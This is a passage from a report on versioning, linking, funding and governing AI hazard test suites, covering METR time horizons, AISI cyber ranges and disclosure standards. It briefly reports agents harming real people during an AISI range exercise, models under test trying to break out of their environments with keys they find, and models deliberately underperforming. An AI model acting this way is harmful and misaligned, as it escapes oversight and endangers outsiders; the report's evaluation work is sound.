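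Safety thresholds also need converting, but from the old scale to the new one. A threshold of 2.0 on the old scale becomes (2.0 − 1.3) ÷ 1.25 = 0.56 on the new one. Keeping the threshold at 2.0 in the new version would let much stronger models pass.

The method fails if anchors leak. Models that have seen an anchor solve it more often, so it looks easier than it is. Suppose that leaks lower the anchors' mean on the new scale from −0.4 to −0.6 without changing their spread. B becomes 0.8 + 1.25 × 0.6 = 1.55, and the model at 1.6 converts to 3.55 instead of 3.3. Because the calculation assumes that the anchors are as hard as ever, it overstates the models' progress by 0.25. Four leaked anchors out of twenty are enough to lower the mean by 0.2 if each looks one unit easier.

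The spread may change as well. If the hardest anchors leaked, they would move towards the others, and the spread might fall to 0.7. The same model would then come out at 3.94, more than half a unit too high. If the easiest ones leaked, the spread might grow to 0.9 and the model would come out at 3.24, slightly too low. Overstating progress is the safer mistake for a hazard test, but it distorts the trend.

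A maintainer can look for leaks by converting each anchor's new difficulty back to the old scale and comparing it with the original. An anchor with a difficulty of 1.0 on the old scale should be at −0.24 on the new one. If it is at −1.24, it converts to −0.25, which makes it look 1.25 units easier than before. The maintainer removes it, recalculates A and B, and checks the rest again. This method can find a few leaked anchors among many sound ones, but if most of them leaked together, none would stand out.

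An anchor can also get easier for a legitimate reason. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares models' results on its full suite, in which about 15% of the tasks are public, with their results on the private tasks alone. Leaving out the public tasks changed most models' 50% time horizons by 5 to 10%, but it cut Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

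Nearly all of that came from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks. Opus 4.5 failed every attempt at one of them, while Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at this type of optimisation problem. METR thinks the scores are legitimate and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can matter. If these tasks had been anchors, removing them would have hidden a real gain. A maintainer who is unsure can publish the link both with and without the suspicious anchors.

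The estimates are also imprecise, because few models take a hazard test. With eight models, the standard error of one item's difficulty is at least 0.71. If a maintainer estimates ten anchors that imprecisely on both scales, the error in B is about 0.36 even if A is exactly right, which is larger than the effect of the leak in the example. With forty anchors the error falls to about 0.18, but forty anchors may be a large part of a hazard test.

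The anchors must also suit the models that take the new version. A model with an ability of 3.3 would solve an average anchor in the example about 92% of the time, so its results give little information about how hard the anchors are. If the maintainer runs the new version only on the newest models and they solve every anchor, the anchors' difficulty can't be estimated, so some weaker models need to take it too.

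Anchors stay in use longer than other items, which gives them more chances to leak. A maintainer can limit this by replacing some of them at each refresh, so that no item serves as an anchor for more than two or three versions. But comparing distant versions then depends on a chain of links, and their errors accumulate. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.2, a comparison across three links has a standard error of about 0.35.

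Sometimes a new version has no usable anchors. SWE-Bench Pro V2 made no task-specific changes to 251 tasks, but every task got the new grading program and a closed network. These changes altered the difficulty of the 251 tasks, so they can't serve as anchors. For example, an agent might fail one of them on V2 because it can no longer download the solution.

### Bridge models

A bridge model takes both the old and the new version, so its results can link them even if they have no items in common. Suppose one model has an ability of 1.0 on the old scale and −0.24 on the new one, and another has 2.0 and 0.56. The two models differ by 1.0 on the old scale and 0.8 on the new one, so A is 1.25 again and B is 1.3. With only one bridge model, the maintainer could estimate B but would have to assume that both scales use the same unit.

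Small errors matter more with this method because the newest model is usually stronger than any bridge model. An ability estimate from 40 well-matched items has a standard error of about 0.32. If the weaker bridge model were estimated at −0.54 on the new scale instead of −0.24, A would be 0.91, and a new model at 1.6 would convert to 2.95 instead of 3.3. That would understate progress, which is the more dangerous mistake for a hazard test. Using more bridge models makes this less likely, especially if their abilities differ widely.

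Bridge models also become unavailable. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models from the first version of its suite. Developers had withdrawn some of the others. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to their scaffolds, and some models had been too far behind the frontier at release to affect the trend. METR ran an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks just before the models went out of service, but had to use its old testing software because the new software was not yet in use. A maintainer should track retirement dates and run departing models on any new items that are ready.

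An evaluator can keep a copy of an open-weight model and run it years later, but a closed model may change without notice while keeping its name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a check for such changes that asks the model some of the same questions again and compares the new answers with those on record. It caught 94 to 97% of runs in which the model had changed or was deliberately doing worse across the board.

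Among the study's 8,911 possible pairs of models, 41 pairs had abilities too close for a 40-item test to separate, yet those pairs disagreed on a median of 1,052 of the 5,255 items. A bridge model that still gets its old score may therefore be a different model, so the maintainer should compare its answers item by item, not just its total score.

AISI tested seven models on both an existing cyber range and a new one, a design suited to linking scores on the two. The exercise had 122 runs in total, or about nine for each model on each range. At a success rate of 50%, nine runs leave a standard error of about 17 percentage points, so no single model would give a precise link. Together, seven models with varied results could still show roughly how much harder the new range is. AISI could also compare the number of steps completed, if both ranges have countable steps.

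### One joint fit over all versions

A maintainer can also put the results from every version into one table of models and items, with a gap wherever a model never took an item. A program then estimates all the abilities and difficulties together on one scale. Anchor items and bridge models both help link the versions, and the maintainer does not need a chain of separate conversions.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a public example that uses whole benchmarks instead of single items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe it as combining about 40 benchmarks on one scale, using a model similar in spirit to item response theory. A benchmark that saturated years ago still helps place older models on that scale, and models tested on both that benchmark and newer ones connect the old results to the new.

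The drawback of this approach is that old scores change when new results come in. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives OpenAI's o1 model a score of 142.3, and a later Epoch table gives the same model 142.7. Epoch puts recent progress at about 14 points a year, so the difference is about ten days' progress and hardly shows on a chart. But if a safety rule had applied at 142.5, o1 would have crossed that threshold without anyone retesting it. The maintainers of a hazard suite that uses a joint fit should date each edition of its scores and state which edition counts for decisions.

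A maintainer can stop old scores from moving by fixing the item difficulties after the first fit. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* keeps each item's difficulty the same from one half-year to the next and estimates only the abilities of new models, so every old item becomes an anchor. An error in the first estimate then stays in all later scores, and if an item leaks, the whole gain is counted as higher ability in the new models.

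A joint fit also assumes that all versions measure the same ability. If version 1 consists of written questions and version 2 requires models to plan laboratory work with software, a model that improved only at using tools would seem to have gained knowledge too.

All the linking methods fail if the versions don't overlap in difficulty. Suppose that every model either solves the whole old version or fails every item on the new one. The results would then look the same whether the new version was slightly harder or much harder. A joint fit can hide this problem, because fitting programs usually assume that abilities cluster around an average. The program then reports a plausible distance between the two versions that comes from this assumption, not from the data.

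AISI's ranges come close to this situation. GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model released between The Last Ones and Zero Energy, seems a natural link between the two, but AISI reports that it never solved Zero Energy. That result sets only an upper limit on its ability on the harder range. If it failed ten out of ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%. The newer Astra models succeeded in every run, which sets only a lower limit on their ability. So neither Sol nor the Astra models can be used to measure how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

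The missing link would have to come from intermediate results. AISI built other ranges after The Last Ones, and some models may have succeeded on those part of the time. AISI could also look for partial progress in the Zero Energy transcripts, such as the number of machines a model had taken over before it stopped. In later rounds, a maintainer can avoid the gap by releasing each version while the best model still fails a fair share of the previous one, which means starting to build earlier.

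### Linking through human time

METR measures task difficulty in human time and fits a curve of success against task length for each model. In METR's experience, changing the tasks moves the scores, even though the unit comes from outside the test and stays the same in every version. Time horizons therefore still seem to need linking.

Version 1.1, released in January 2026, increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring was faulty or models could cheat on them. The other 102 original tasks stayed the same. The number of tasks that would take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, and estimates for the strongest models became more precise as a result. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the uncertainty range fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

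The new version also moved individual models, in both directions.

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
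| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Almost all of these changes were within the uncertainty that METR had already reported. But the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, which made the trend steeper. Since 2023, the time horizon had doubled every 165 days according to version 1.0 and every 131 days according to version 1.1. At those rates, it grows by a factor of about 4.6 or 6.9 a year, respectively. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things. It accepts this difference in exchange for a better suite.

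METR also calculated a trend starting in 2019, using version 1.0 results for the three oldest models and version 1.1 results for the rest. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as before. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because both calculations used the same results for the early models, which METR had not re-run. A chart that combines versions should mark which version each point comes from, as METR's does.

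METR changed its testing software at the same time, moving from its own system to Inspect, an open-source one from AISI. To separate the effect of that change from the effect of the new tasks, it ran five models on the old tasks with both systems. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes on the old system to 6.0 on the new one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better with the old software. On the new tasks, three models got nearly the same horizons with both systems, including 116 and 119 minutes for o3. METR concluded that the software explained only a small part of the differences between versions.

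On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a statistical error that had affected its estimates of 50% horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time. METR fits a curve for each model, and the curve's slope shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A penalty in METR's program had made every slope a little too shallow. This matters most for strong models, because their 50% horizons lie near or beyond the longest tasks and so depend on the slope. For example, if a model solves 70% of ten-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is about 34 hours with a slope of 0.7 and about 41 hours with a slope of 0.6. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on those of earlier models.

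Under the numbering rule, this correction would have produced version 1.1.1, but METR kept the number 1.1. Anyone who quotes a version 1.1 horizon therefore needs to say whether it comes from before or after 3 March.

Other reasonable choices would have moved the scores as much as the mistake did. METR tried several other curves, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. In another test, it treated Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, and the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's few failures on easy tasks had made the original curve shallower, which raised the estimate for long tasks. Scores near the top of a suite can therefore depend heavily on statistical choices, and so can a link between versions based on those scores.

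The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of single timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. People timed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and METR's figures for the rest are estimates. Errors in the longest tasks are likely to be overestimates, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to end up among the longest. When METR capped all tasks at eight hours, recent models' horizons fell by 10 to 15%. AISI's estimates of how long a task models can handle also rely on human times, so they probably have similar problems.

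The extra headroom did not last long. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the expanded suite as nearly saturated a month after its release. A third version will need much longer tasks, and most of the tasks it shares with version 1.1 will be ones that the strongest models already solve.

### AISI's move to offline tests

Test conditions can change for reasons unrelated to measurement. In the exercise with seven models and two ranges, AISI allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. Agents acted against real people during that exercise, and AISI tightened its internet controls afterwards. It kept the internet off in every run when it tested models on Zero Energy, according to the statement Mathur quotes.

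Under the numbering rule, tests that move offline begin a new series. The change probably lowers scores, because a model without internet access can't look up documentation or download tools. When SWE-Bench Pro Verified blocked the sources of leaked solutions, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. The drop should be smaller on a private AISI range, because nobody has published solutions to it.

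The Astra models succeeded on Zero Energy without internet access. Going offline would only have held them back, so it can't explain their success. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is harder to interpret because it might have succeeded with internet access. Part of the gap between the models might come from how well each one works offline.

Normally a maintainer would link the two conditions by testing some bridge models under both. Here, running them online would recreate the circumstances that led to the incident. AISI could use weaker models for those runs, with its new monitoring in place, but weaker models might gain less from the internet than strong ones do. It could also give models an offline copy of public documentation and common tools, which would bring the tests closer to an attacker's conditions without putting outsiders at risk. If neither option works, AISI should end the old series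 and mark a break in the trend.

The next version of Zero Energy will start models both outside and inside the network. These should be separate tests, because a combined score wouldn't show whether a model had improved at getting in or at moving around once inside. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are of limited use as bridge models because both got perfect scores on the first version. If they fail some runs on the new version, that will show it is harder, but not by how much.

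### A fixed trend series beside a changing test

Tests of people faced the same conflict between current content and comparable scores long before tests of AI models did. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal programme that tests samples of school pupils, has run two kinds of assessment. The main assessment changes with school curricula, so it measures pupils against current expectations. The long-term trend assessment, which goes back to the early 1970s, tests pupils aged 9, 13 and 17 on content that has changed much less, so people can use it to compare generations.

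The programme has also broken its trend by accident. In 1986 it changed the make-up and timing of its reading booklets, and the scores of 9- and 17-year-olds fell implausibly far. In 1988 it gave the old and new booklets to comparable groups of pupils and found that the changes in procedure explained much of the fall. When it revised the trend assessment in 2004, it ran the old and new versions in the same year to measure the effect of the revision directly. METR's runs with two software systems served the same purpose.

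A hazard suite could copy this by keeping a small set of items fixed and running it on every new model, alongside a main suite that changes. The fixed set would saturate much sooner than it does in schools. Pupils' average scores usually move by a few points on a 500-point scale between rounds, while Cybench went from mostly unsolved to saturated in about two years. A fixed set for AI models needs a very wide range of difficulty, including items no model can solve yet, but it will still saturate.

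A pupil also takes the test only once, and the next group of nine-year-olds has not seen it, whereas every run of a closed model exposes the items to its developer again. The assessment tests large samples chosen to represent all pupils of an age, but there are few frontier models, and METR says it skips some releases because of limited capacity. The trend for models can therefore depend on which ones an evaluator had time to run.

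An evaluator with a copy of an open-weight model can test it on every future version of a suite, whereas nobody can give a new test to the nine-year-olds of 1971. A maintainer could therefore keep a fixed panel of models as well as a fixed set of items. AISI estimates that 100 million tokens with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19. At that price, ten runs each by five similarly priced models would cost about $60 on a range where each run uses 100 million tokens. The panel needs a new member at every refresh, because models that fail everything on the new version can't link it to the old one.

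## Who would pay for, refresh and govern a standing suite

A fixed panel of models and items is useful only if someone is still running it years later. Most hazard tests depend on annual budgets, grants or contracts, and one of the main government testers changed its leader, name and publishing policy in 2026. Whoever sets up a standing suite has to settle who pays, who owns the items and who decides on changes.

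### Who runs hazard tests now

Taxpayers fund AISI, which is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT plans to spend £60 million on it in each year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, slightly less than the £66 million it had the year before. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If ministers spread that money over the same four years, AISI would have about £90 million a year. The trade body techUK had asked for more AISI funding on behalf of industry, according to its *Budget Bytes*, so at least some technology companies want the institute to have more money.

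AISI's American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts a $10 million federal loan spread over two years, which brings the 2026 total to about $15 million. It estimates that AISI has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff.

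In May 2026 CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers often gave it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The following month officials told it to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, but it continued testing.

DualChem is the first test to come out of CAISSI's partnership with Scale AI. In February 2025 they announced a cooperative research agreement, a contract for a government body and a company to do research together. Scale asked which national-security field to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Scale announced the test in October 2026, about 20 months after the agreement, though the partners may not have worked on it throughout. The 600 questions remain private.

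DualChem's questions cover areas such as molecular design and synthesis, and their answers could be used for good or harm, whereas earlier chemistry tests used openly harmful requests. FedScoop reports that Scale tested about 30 models, which typically answered half the questions correctly. Models often identified a question's harmful use and answered anyway, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. These refusal results concern safeguards, so a maintainer should report them separately from the accuracy score.

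SecureBio has several kinds of funder. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, list a multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, several grants from the Frontier Model Forum, and licence fees from developers that use its tests. SecureBio also has a research contract with the US centre and a part in a contract to supply biology evaluations to the EU AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. Mueller and Donoughe give no sums, but SecureBio's AI team tripled in 2025.

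Irregular works closely with governments and with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. Gray Swan has written 17 private benchmarks so far and publishes a report on each model it tests. It also runs public competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards. It has paid over $1 million in prizes and collected 8.5 million conversations, or about 12 cents per conversation. Competitions are therefore a cheap source of attacks on safeguards, but they would not produce checked questions on virology.

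Developers pay for their own in-house tests and have the easiest access to model versions without safeguards. They also choose which outsiders get access. The Associated Press points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have promoted independent evaluation firms but can limit those firms' access or stop using them.

### What became of the US deadline of 1 August

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, decides the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to such models for up to 30 days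 before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order covers only hacking, so it did not change biology and chemistry tests.

The White House said that it had finished the framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described some of the contents, citing people briefed at White House meetings. The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, and does not clearly define either criterion. During the review, the government has to store models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs.

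The framework was still secret in mid-September, and neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or even disclose that it had happened, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to release the framework. The Protect Democracy Project, another non-profit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials then declined to hand over key documents.

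Keeping the items secret protects the test, but secrecy about the threshold is harder to justify. If the agencies replace some items with harder ones and leave the threshold unchanged, a model that would have been covered in August might not be covered in December, and nobody outside government could tell. The agencies could publish version numbers, dates and linking errors without revealing any items. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller developers object to the secrecy because they can't find out which models the framework covers.

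The 30-day window also makes a standing suite more useful than tests written for each model. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, so a government could not design a test like it in the 30 days after receiving a model. Running the test could also take up much of the window, since ten runs by GPT-6 Astra at its median time of 42.6 hours would take almost 18 days if AISI ran them one after another.

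### Five ways to pay for a suite

The table compares five possible arrangements. The entries are judgments about the typical case, and a well-written contract or law could change several of them.

| Arrangement | Independence from developers | Speed | Access to unreleased models | Continuity | Owner of the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | High, though ministers can interfere | Moderate | By voluntary agreement, often without safeguards | Depends on budgets and politics | The state |
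| Levy on developers | High if a public body sets the fee | Slow to start, because it needs a law | The law could require it | Strong while the law lasts | The public body |
| Industry consortium | Low | Fast | Best | Lasts while members agree | The members |
| Philanthropy | High | Fast | Only if developers agree | Ends with the grant | Usually the grantee |
| Paid evaluators | Limited, because the client can leave | Fast | Set by contract | Lasts while clients pay | Usually the evaluator |

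A government institute can combine independence with access, as AISI has done. It tests models before release and works with other public bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer reports that in the cards for their recent models, OpenAI and Anthropic credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and the US centre, CAISI, with none. OpenAI has nevertheless called for CAISI to get more resources and responsibilities.

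The US centre also shows how exposed such a body can be to politics. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Hindustan Times reports that some officials put this down to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His replacement left within months, and the head of the parent institute is now also acting director. Associated Press reports that officials have asked staff to report informally to a White House office, which critics fear could lead to altered or muted findings. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

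Some of these weaknesses come from the centre's lack of a legal basis. Neither developers nor federal agencies have to act on its results. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would write the centre's duties into law and raise its budget to $20 million. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million, but they have not introduced it. According to Transformer, a dispute over another of the draft's provisions has left it almost no chance of passing in this Congress. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, has objected that overzealous testing, whoever runs it, could slow the release of new models.

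A levy would charge developers directly and give the money to a public body. Drug companies have paid similar fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews since the early 1990s, under a scheme that Congress must renew every five years. Critics have long argued that the fees make the agency too attentive to the companies that pay them. A levy on AI developers would face the same criticism, and it would need a fixed fee formula so that an unhappy company could not threaten to withhold money.

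The two US bills would fund CAISSI with public money. The nearest thing to a levy is a requirement in the draft by Obernolte and Trahan that frontier companies have an outside auditor licensed by CAISSI. Companies would presumably pay the auditors themselves. The draft would not require them to follow the auditors' recommendations.

A levy also needs a legal list of who owes it, and Trump's executive order rules out using its testing provisions to create mandatory licences or permits. Some of the models a suite should cover would come from foreign developers or from groups that publish open-weight models and earn little from them, so the large American companies would be paying to test their competitors' models. A fee based on revenue would be fairer to small developers than a flat one, but the suite would then depend on money from the few companies with the most revenue.

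An industry consortium has the best access to the models, since its members own them. Anthropic is writing a shared benchmark with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners that measures how much harm follows when someone gets past a model's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum already gives out grants and shares SecureBio's virology test with its members. But Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told Associated Press that letting developers police their own models weakens independent checks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting hazard tests, note that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. A consortium's members would all benefit from a test that understates risk, so competition between them would do little to prevent one.

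Philanthropy is faster than government and independent of the companies under test. Coefficient Giving's multi-year grant lets SecureBio plan and hire further ahead. The main weakness is that few donors fund this work, so if one changed its priorities, several testing groups might lose money in the same year. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which reports on AI testing, though Transformer discloses this in its article. Philanthropists cannot make a developer hand over an unreleased model.

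Paid evaluators can hire specialists quickly and sell the same test to several clients, which spreads the cost. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have promoted independent evaluation firms. But a firm that depends on income from three or four developers has a reason to avoid upsetting them. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn says that encouraging companies to hire evaluators leaves it unclear what government testing is for. Governments can be the client instead, as with DualChem. Fenkell of Scale AI said the company could build such tests "over and over again" in any field the government cares about, while officials analysed the results and made the policy decisions.

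In practice these arrangements are combined, and SecureBio already receives money from four of the five kinds of source. For a hazard suite, the best combination is probably a public body that owns the test items, approves each version of the suite, and pays specialists to write the items under contract. Because the public body owns the items, it can change contractors without starting over. A levy would protect the suite from annual budget fights better than a grant or an appropriation. Until a legislature passes a levy, a multi-year budget such as AISI's comes closest to that protection.

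### What a suite costs in a year

It is easy to estimate the cost of writing questions, but also to overrate its importance. Writing 300 new questions at 12 expert-hours each and $150 an hour would cost $540,000. The table adds the other costs of a suite with 300 new questions and two new cyber ranges a year. Most of the assumptions are rough, but the $168 per run is AISI's median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy.

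| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking questions | 340 drafts, of which about 12% fail, at 12 hours each and $150 an hour | $612,000 |
| Expert baseline | Five specialists per item, 30 minutes each, $150 an hour | $112,500 |
| Two cyber ranges | Four engineers for five months on each, at $250,000 a year per engineer | $833,000 |
| Permanent staff | Six people at $250,000 a year | $1,500,000 |
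| Runs on 20 models | Ten runs on each range at $168, and five runs of 300 questions at $1 an answer | $97,000 |
| Security, legal work and offices | 20% of the other costs | $631,000 |
| Total | | $3.8 million |

Question writing accounts for only about 16% of the total cost, and permanent staff account for about 40%. If a funder pays for new questions but not for staff, nobody will have time to repair the test.

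The price of expert time is the least certain figure. Liu and colleagues paid $200 per attempt on ABC-Bench, or about $39 an hour. At that rate the questions would cost $159,000. WMDP's multiple-choice questions cost about $48 each. This budget allows $1,800 per draft, about 37 times as much. Specialists in rare fields may well charge more than $150 an hour, and doubling that rate would raise the total to about $4.7 million.

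The budget also assumes one refresh a year. If a tenfold margin lasts about eight months, as in the earlier example, the maintainer needs nearly three question sets every two years, and the yearly total rises to about $4.2 million. The security estimate may be too low. David Slater of the security company Armadin told Axios that models under test try to break out of their environments, using whatever keys they can find. Trials in which novices do laboratory work would cost extra.

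A suite of this size would cost 38% of CAISI's $10 million appropriation, leaving less for its other duties, such as testing foreign models and coordinating agencies. It would cost about a twentieth of AISI's planned annual budget. If the twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025 split the cost equally, each would pay about $315,000. The cost is therefore small for the large developers and manageable for a well-funded institute. The scarcest resource is probably qualified people.

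### Who approves a new version and who sees the items

Changing a suite can change a safety decision, so the people who gain from the decision should not approve the change. A small panel could approve changes instead, with a statistician, a specialist in each hazard and someone from the body that uses the scores. Item writers can advise the panel but should not vote on their own items, and developers should have no vote.

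The numbering rule can also determine how much approval a change needs. The technical lead can approve a correction and log it. Before approving a refresh, the panel should see the results of the anchor items and bridge models, along with the linking error and the converted safety thresholds. Before approving a new series, it should also ask everyone who bases decisions on the suite what they will use until the new scale has a threshold.

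The panel should also decide in advance when changes take effect. Changing the suite between a model's test and the announcement of its result invites suspicion, even if the change is sound. The simplest rule is that any model already under test finishes on the version it started with. If the panel finds a serious error in the meantime, it can publish the model's scores with and without the correction.

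Few people need to see all the items. A writer needs only the items they wrote, and a checker needs only one batch. The staff who run the suite need the full held-out set but not the reserve. The White House framework reportedly limits which employees can reach a developer's model and requires detailed logs, and a maintainer can apply the same rules to its items. After a leak, the maintainer can use the logs to find out who had opened the leaked items.

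Test items are most exposed when they are sent to a closed model's developer. One option is to run the test in an environment that neither side can fully inspect, so that the developer does not see the questions and the evaluator does not see the model. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre began working with the non-profit OpenMined in March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. The centre's agreements with developers also allow tests in classified environments. Until such methods are routine, a maintainer depends on its contracts with developers to protect its items.

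Developers will want to see some items, particularly when a score counts against them. A maintainer could instead show the disputed items to a reviewer whom both sides accept.

### What each run should disclose

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM, short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. It covers chemical and biological benchmarks, though they think it would be fairly easy to extend to hacking, and it includes a three-page template for developers to fill in. The table lists the main disclosures under STREAM's six headings, with examples from published tests where each disclosure matters.

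| Heading | What to disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The ability and threat in question, the results that would rule concern in or out, and an example item | OpenAI has no threshold yet for its simulated-laboratory test |
| Test construction and scoring | Number and type of items, scoring method, and how the writers made and checked the key | xAI's and SecureBio's virology scores may come from different questions |
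| Elicitation | Exact model version, active safeguards, and the methods used to draw out the ability | GPT-5.6 Sol set a record without safeguards and refused with them |
| Model performance | Average or best result, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other conditions | Claude Opus 4.5 has Cybench scores of 0.82 and 0.89 |
| Baseline | Who the experts were, how the evaluators recruited them, and how their test differed from the model's | ABC-Bench's experts had an earlier version of the instructions |
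| Interpretation | The conclusion, the result that would overturn it, any disagreements, and the time allowed for judging results before release | Critics said that OpenAI never explained what would have changed its judgment of o3 |

McCaslin and colleagues note that developers write model reports on tight commercial schedules, often with several teams working at once, which makes mistakes more likely. A standing suite can reduce that pressure because the threat, the construction of the test and the expert baseline stay the same for every model tested on the same version. The maintainer can describe them once, and evaluators then need to add only the elicitation, results and interpretation for each run.

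STREAM's checklist has a line for the exact version of the model but no separate line for the version of the test. Reports from a standing suite need to include the test version, the linking error, the token budget and who paid for the run. They should also state whether the developer saw the result before publication and asked for changes.

Some disclosures would be dangerous, such as a detailed example item about a pathogen. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave those details out of the public report and show them to an independent third party, such as a government safety institute, which then adds a statement to the report. An institute that runs its own suite can't be the independent reviewer of its own tests. AISI and the US centre have agreed to share research and model testing, so each could in principle review the other's suite, as long as the items are not classified.

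STREAM assesses how well a report describes an evaluation, so a poorly designed test could meet every item on the checklist. Complete reporting does, however, let outsiders see the test's weaknesses. Two of STREAM's eight authors work at SecureBio, which licenses tests to developers, so they helped write a standard that applies to their employer's products. That link may have made the standard more practical, but a suite's maintainers should declare links of this kind.

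### Errors and incidents

Gray Swan's tracker has a page for reporting errors and a public log of changes, which is more than some larger projects offer. Maintainers also need to respond to reports. The auditor who found unsolvable tasks in SWE-Bench Pro reported them and got no reply. A maintainer can promise a reply within a fixed time, such as two weeks, and publish every confirmed error with the number of scores it changed. For a private test, most reports will come from evaluators, item checkers and developers, so their contracts should let them report errors without asking permission.

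Evaluators should keep the full record of each run. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that checking only the final result can hide a serious mistake made along the way. Anyone who reports a grading fault can also use the records to identify the runs it affected.

Accidents during testing need a separate record because a test can harm outsiders even when its scores are correct. AISI made its own incident public. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September, reports that the White House's final framework had no process for reporting incidents publicly. The operators of a suite that runs hacking agents should publish at least the date, the kind of harm and the change they made in response, and should hold back technical details until the people affected have fixed the problem.

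### Declaring conflicts of interest

Every source of money brings some conflict of interest, so a maintainer has to declare and manage the conflicts it can't avoid. SecureBio, which has been open about its work, tests models and has also supplied developers with training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics, which they used to filter what models learn. Mueller and Donoughe report that this work fed directly into the design of several frontier models. It probably reduced risk, but if SecureBio then tests one of those models and finds that it knows little about dangerous pathogens, SecureBio is partly assessing how well its own filter worked.

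In its change log for 2 December 2026, Gray Swan mentions results for a version of a model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", which appears to be one of the company's own products. Someone from another organisation should run that test, or repeat a sample of it, even though the scores may be fair and the label lets readers notice the connection.

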